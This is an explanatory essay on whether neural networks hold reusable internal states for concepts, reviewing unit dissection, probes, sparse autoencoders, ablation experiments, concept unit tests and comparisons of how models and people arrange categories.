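Two networks can sort pictures equally well in different ways. One might enter a similar internal state whenever a picture shows a dog, then use that state to choose a label, answer a question or write a caption. Another might add up many separate cues, such as fur, leads and lawns, with no single state for dogs. A reusable state for dogs could support all the abilities that Price expected of someone with the concept, while the cues might be useful only for labelling. Researchers have several ways to look for such a state.

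### Units that respond to a category

In a convolutional network, a *unit* is one filter, which produces an output at each position in the picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched units with categories in three steps:

1. They collected pictures in which people had marked the area of each object, part, material or colour, such as a dog, a wheel or some grass.
2. They ran the pictures through a network and marked where each unit was most active, keeping the top 0.5 per cent of positions across all the pictures.
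3. For each unit and category, they divided the area that the two sets of marks shared by the total area that either covered.

If a unit's marks and the dogs each cover 100 squares and share 20 of them, together they cover 180 squares, so the score is 20/180, or 0.11. A unit counted as a detector if its score was above 0.04.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a network trained to label 365 kinds of scene, such as runways and ski resorts. Its training labels did not include "aeroplane", but one of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responded to aeroplanes. Using that unit alone, the researchers picked out airliners and warplanes in ImageNet photographs with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

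The same unit's overlap score was only 0.09. Freiesleben objects that such scores are unimpressive, since even the best examples in the 2017 study reached only about 0.30. But the scores are low partly because of how they are calculated. In the 2020 study, a unit's marks always covered 1 per cent of all positions. If aeroplanes covered 0.1 per cent, even a unit that found every one of them could score no more than 0.1. Freiesleben also objects that in one network as many as 37 units matched "aeroplane", while most units matched nothing on the list, and this criticism is harder to answer.

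An aeroplane unit might respond only to how aeroplanes usually look. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found units that responded to more varied images in CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to match pictures with captions. Some responded to a particular person or character, such as Lady Gaga or Spider-Man, in photographs, drawings and pictures of the written name. A face and a written name look nothing alike, so these units cannot have been responding to a shared appearance. But CLIP could also mistake a written name for the thing it names. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

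Finding a unit for dogs does not show that a network needs one. Suppose one unit gives 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and another does the same for cars. Engineers could replace them with two units, one giving their sum and the other their difference. A dog would produce 1 and 1, and a car would produce 1 and −1. Neither new unit would respond only to dogs, but the next layer could recover the old dog signal by adding the two outputs and halving the result. Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to mix 256 units in a similar way, and found that 80 per cent fewer distinct categories had a detector. With a matching change to the next layer, the network would give the same answers as before.

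Training therefore aligns categories with units more often than would happen by chance, but the network can sort without this alignment. In Kenny's terms, the original network and the mixed one are different vehicles of the same ability.

### Reading a category from a whole layer

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on the activity of a whole layer. The simplest kind multiplies each unit's output by a weight, adds the results, and labels the input "dog" if the total is high enough. This kind of probe would work equally well before and after the units were mixed, because it can detect a category that is spread over many of them.

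A probe can also fit groupings that the network has not learned. In a layer with 512 units, some set of weights will almost always separate 500 pictures into any two groups, even groups assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on pictures it was not trained on.

A probe that works on new pictures may still have found the wrong category. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the probe's training pictures, a probe meant to detect basketballs might detect orange instead. A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. In the same way, an X-ray may show a patient's age, but a doctor checking for a fracture might never use it. To test whether a network used a concept, Been Kim and colleagues in 2018 used probes to find a direction in the network's activity for that concept, then measured how much a small shift in that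 direction would change the network's answers. They found, for example, that one network relied on red to recognise fire engines.

### Separating activity into features

Probes can find only what researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that divides a layer's activity into features without being given a list. It rewrites the activity *x* as a sum,

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …,

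where each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity across the layer and each *a* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training favours accurate sums in which nearly every *a* is zero. The list of patterns can be much longer than the number of units, because a layer can represent many features by using different combinations of the same units.

In 2024 Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts pictures. One feature was active when text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and also when the model received a photograph of it. Anthropic had trained the autoencoder only on activity produced by text, so the link with photographs came from the model.

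But the list of features depends partly on the autoencoder. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders several times on the same activity from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only about 30 per cent were shared. The same year, Patrick Leask and colleagues showed that a feature for Einstein could be broken up into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Features may also have gaps. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues found that a feature for words beginning with S could miss the word "short" because a separate feature for that word was active instead.

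These findings show that the same activity can be divided up in many ways. They do not show that the model's own states are unstable, because the activity was the same each time. An autoencoder feature that someone can label "Einstein" is therefore weak evidence that the model has one state for him. A feature that appears in every run is a better candidate for such a state, though it might still have no effect within the model.

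### Changing the internal state

Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by changing that state and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes too. Bau and colleagues did this with the scene network by setting some of its units to zero, then measuring how accurately it could tell ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts told from other scenes, % |
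|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 |

The four units most important for recognising ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the 20 most important units lowered the network's accuracy across all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. The network therefore recognised ski resorts mainly through a small group of units, several of which responded to things a person might mention when explaining how she recognised one.

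Changes to a picture generator can have equally specific effects. When Bau and colleagues made trees disappear from a generator's pictures, it filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees would have hidden. When they switched on 20 units associated with doors, it drew a door whose size and style suited the building. It did this where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree.

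#### Freiesleben's challenge

Freiesleben argues that a part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. It must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must take away or alter what the network can do with the concept. He says he would accept that a network represents human concepts in single units if someone showed him that its units met both conditions.

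Freiesleben thinks the existing evidence falls short. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured how much accuracy a network lost on each class of picture when researchers removed one unit. This is more informative than the average loss over hundreds of classes, which can hide serious damage to one of them. But according to him, the loss for a class averaged only about 8 per cent and reached 50 per cent in an extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units from the network mentioned earlier would probably do little harm.

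The ski-resort experiment gives some reason to doubt that guess. For each of the 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units reduced the network's accuracy to 53 per cent on average, close to chance. But the experiment does not meet his challenge, because the researchers had to remove a group of units to produce this effect, and they chose those units for their importance to ski resorts. To show that a snow unit represents snow, they would have to remove it and find that the network could no longer do anything that depends on recognising snow.

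Other evidence suggests that specialised units are not helpful in general. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos found that discouraging units from specialising during training could improve a network's accuracy. But Freiesleben's two conditions apply equally to groups of units or directions in a layer. A network's ability to recognise dogs need not depend on a single unit, just as a person's need not depend on a single brain cell.

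### Four tests of a concept

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, based a set of tests on Jerry Fodor's view that concepts are parts of thoughts, can be reused in new combinations, and cause what a thinker does. They invented 18 kinds of picture with names such as "dax" and "blick". Each kind combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or a ring), one of three shapes (oval, rectangle or polygon) and either clean or fuzzy edges. A dax, for example, was a horizontal layout of ovals with clean edges.

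The study tested five networks, three of which had already been trained on large collections of pictures. It used a simple classifier to predict a picture's name from each network's final internal representation, and probes to test whether that representation also encoded the picture's layout, shape and edge.

| Property | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | When only the layout, shape or edge of a picture changes, the name changes to match. | About 98 per cent of names were right. |
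| Reusable | A probe that learns "vertical" from some kinds of picture also recognises it in others. | Probes did well after varied training, and got about 75 per cent right after training on one kind for each layout. |
| Modular | After researchers remove layout from the representation, probes can no longer find it but still find shape and edge. | The networks mostly passed, though removing one property sometimes damaged another. |
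| Causally active | After researchers remove layout, the classifier can no longer tell apart kinds that differ only in layout. | All five networks failed. |

The networks named pictures less reliably when they could use colour as a shortcut. In one version of the training set, 99 per cent of the pictures of each kind had a colour specific to that kind. When the colours no longer matched, the networks with earlier training still named about 75 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with under 6 per cent for guessing. Even when every training picture had the matching colour, these networks used the intended features about half the time.

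People did worse than the networks at naming the original pictures. They gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time and often confused clean and fuzzy edges. Lovering and Pavlick do not conclude that people lacked the concepts, since someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat.

The causal test could have failed for more than one reason. A network might represent "horizontal" and "oval" separately but also have a state for the combination, and the classifier might use only the combined state. Or the method might have removed too little, since it deleted only the direction that best distinguished the layouts, and the classifier could have relied on others. But when Lovering and Pavlick deleted more directions, they also damaged information about the other properties.

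Lovering and Pavlick also looked at earlier layers. Probes could detect a picture's layout and shape at earlier layers than its kind, as one would expect if the network built the kind out of those parts. But when a probe mistook an oval for a rectangle, the classifier at that layer did not usually make the corresponding mistake about the same picture. They consider this inconclusive, because the probe and the classifier could both have been guessing.

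Finding a representation with a probe does not establish that a network uses it. These networks had a reusable representation of "oval", but the experiments did not show that the networks used it to recognise a dax.

### Comparing how models and people arrange things

Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed in 1970 that internal representations might reflect the similarities among things without resembling the things themselves. For example, the representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than that of a circle. Researchers can therefore compare the similarities among categories in a model with those in people, even though networks and brains have very different parts.

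A common test is to show people three objects and ask which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object provides a context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes the first large collection of such judgements, 1.46 million responses from 5,301 people about 1,854 kinds of object. These objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so researchers have to estimate most of the similarities.

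#### Choosing the odd one out

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a larger set of 4.7 million human judgements. They gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as written descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures. They looked for a small number of dimensions that could explain the choices made by each system and by people.

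Their method gives every object a non-negative number on each of 66 dimensions. To find how similar two objects are, the researchers multiply the two objects' numbers on each dimension and add the products. Suppose a tomato has 2 for food and 1 for redness, milk has 2 for food and 1 for whiteness, and a table has 2 for furniture, with zeros elsewhere. Tomato and milk then have a similarity of 2 × 2 = 4, and neither has any similarity to the table, so the table is the odd one out.

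| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the dimensions predicted, % | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Highest possible, given inconsistent choices, % | 65.1 | 73.8 | 67.2 |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories, % | 83.4 | 78.3 | 87.1 |

Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and all three sets included some related to animals, food and transport. People's choices also depended on colours such as red and white and on shapes such as tubes. The models had no dimensions for these, but they had narrower ones for vegetables, headwear and livestock.

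The percentages in the first row show how well the dimensions derived from each system's choices predicted more choices by the same system, not how often models and people agreed. The models' choices were therefore orderly, and grouped objects into familiar categories, but they could still often differ from people's.

#### Robins, penguins and compression

People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences inside more than 40 language models, using psychologists' classic data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. They first clustered the models' representations of the items and compared the clusters with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60, matching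 or beating models a hundred times larger.

The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the representation of a word such as "robin" was to that of its category, "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models of the kind used in chatbots. The layers that separated the categories best reflected typicality less well than the input layers did.

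Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress information more efficiently than people but lose meaning as a result. Their measure adds two quantities, and a lower total counts as more efficient. The first is the number of bits needed to identify an item's group, which is one bit for eight items in two groups of four and three bits for eight items in separate groups. The second is the average distance from items to their group's centre in a space of internal representations.

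The models' groups got lower totals than the human categories, but the comparison favours the models. The method that formed the models' groups is designed to keep items close to their group's centre in that space, while human categories such as "bird" and "furniture" were not devised for that purpose. The result therefore does not show that people have inefficient concepts. The measure also did not predict how well models did on a general test of knowledge.

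#### Dogs and fish

Networks that learn from pictures have a different weakness. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked 473 people to choose the odd one out in sets of three. Some sets showed things from very different categories, some showed things from the same category, and some tested the boundary between categories. The answer most people chose counted as correct.

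| Kind of triplet | Ordinary networks, % right | After further training, % right | Agreement of one person with the others, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Same category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Boundary between categories | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

The ordinary networks were good at finding the boundaries between categories but poor at comparing very different things. One network placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The researchers think that training mainly improves networks' ability to distinguish things that are easily confused, and does little to make them group dogs and fish together as animals.

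To correct this, they adjusted one network to match people's odd-one-out choices, used it to judge many new triplets, and trained other networks on its judgements. Afterwards, pictures of lizards were closer to pictures of other animals. The networks could match the majority choice more often than individual people did. They also became better at learning a new category from one labelled picture in 32 of 40 comparisons. The broader arrangement therefore made the networks more capable, but they had learned it from human judgements.

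#### Why the findings conflict

Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as human-like, while Shani and colleagues emphasise how they differ from human concepts. One reason for the different emphasis is that sorting objects into 18 broad categories is much less demanding than ranking birds by how typical they are. Shani and colleagues also found that models agreed well with humans on the broad categories.

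They also measured different things. Du and colleagues studied what models chose, while Shani and colleagues studied distances between internal representations. Du and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts pictures. Similarities based on its choices correlated with people's at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for those based on internal distances. A model may therefore encode more about similarity than a simple measure of distance captures. But for the language model Llama 3.1 the figures were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.49, so the difference in method cannot explain the whole conflict.

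The way researchers question a model can affect how its concepts appear to be arranged. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of measuring how people and models arrange concepts: listing features, choosing between objects in triplets, and rating pairs. People's answers gave much the same arrangement on all three tasks. The arrangement based on GPT-3's triplet choices accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the one based on people's feature lists, but less than half of the variation in the one based on GPT-3's own feature lists. GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent, but agreement with people on one task does not show that a model uses the same arrangement for every task.

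Language models do well with broad categories and picture networks do not, perhaps partly because writers call both dogs and fish "animals". But training on words is not enough to produce the human arrangement in tests with pictures. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learn from both text and pictures, did about as well as the better picture networks or slightly better. Among the ordinary networks, the best on very different categories was DINOv2, which trains on pictures without labels or captions.

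On a dispositional account, a model's choices are more direct evidence than the distances between its internal representations, which matter only if they affect those choices.

### What kind of state it is

The internal states researchers have found are not much like mental images. An aeroplane unit's output does not resemble an aeroplane, and a CLIP unit that responds to both a face and a written name could not resemble both. A network's arrangement of categories may match the relations between things, as Shepard and Chipman proposed, but an imagist needs the image of a dog itself to resemble a dog.

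The door units in the picture generator come closest to an image, since they help to produce one. But the same activity in these units produced different doors in different places, and no door in the sky. This activity is more like Hume's readiness to imagine one door or another than like a picture of a particular door. The generator could only make pictures, so it could not use this readiness to think about doors.

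A state can be the basis of a disposition only if it contributes to what the system does. The units for ski resorts contribute, because the network could hardly recognise ski resorts without them. Lovering and Pavlick's experiments did not show that the states for "horizontal" and "oval" contribute to what their networks do. A state that a probe can find but the network never uses would be neither an image nor the basis of an ability.

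The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a better candidate for the basis of a concept than a unit that only helps with labelling, because it is active for both words and pictures and can change what the model writes. When Anthropic held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. But someone who has the concept of a bridge can think about one without claiming to be one, and an effect produced at that level is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

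A smaller change would be more informative. Suppose researchers altered one state in a model that both writes and draws. If the model then gave spiders six legs in both its sentences and its pictures, that would be good evidence that the two abilities share a basis. If only the sentences changed, the state would contribute to what the model writes about spiders but not to what it draws.
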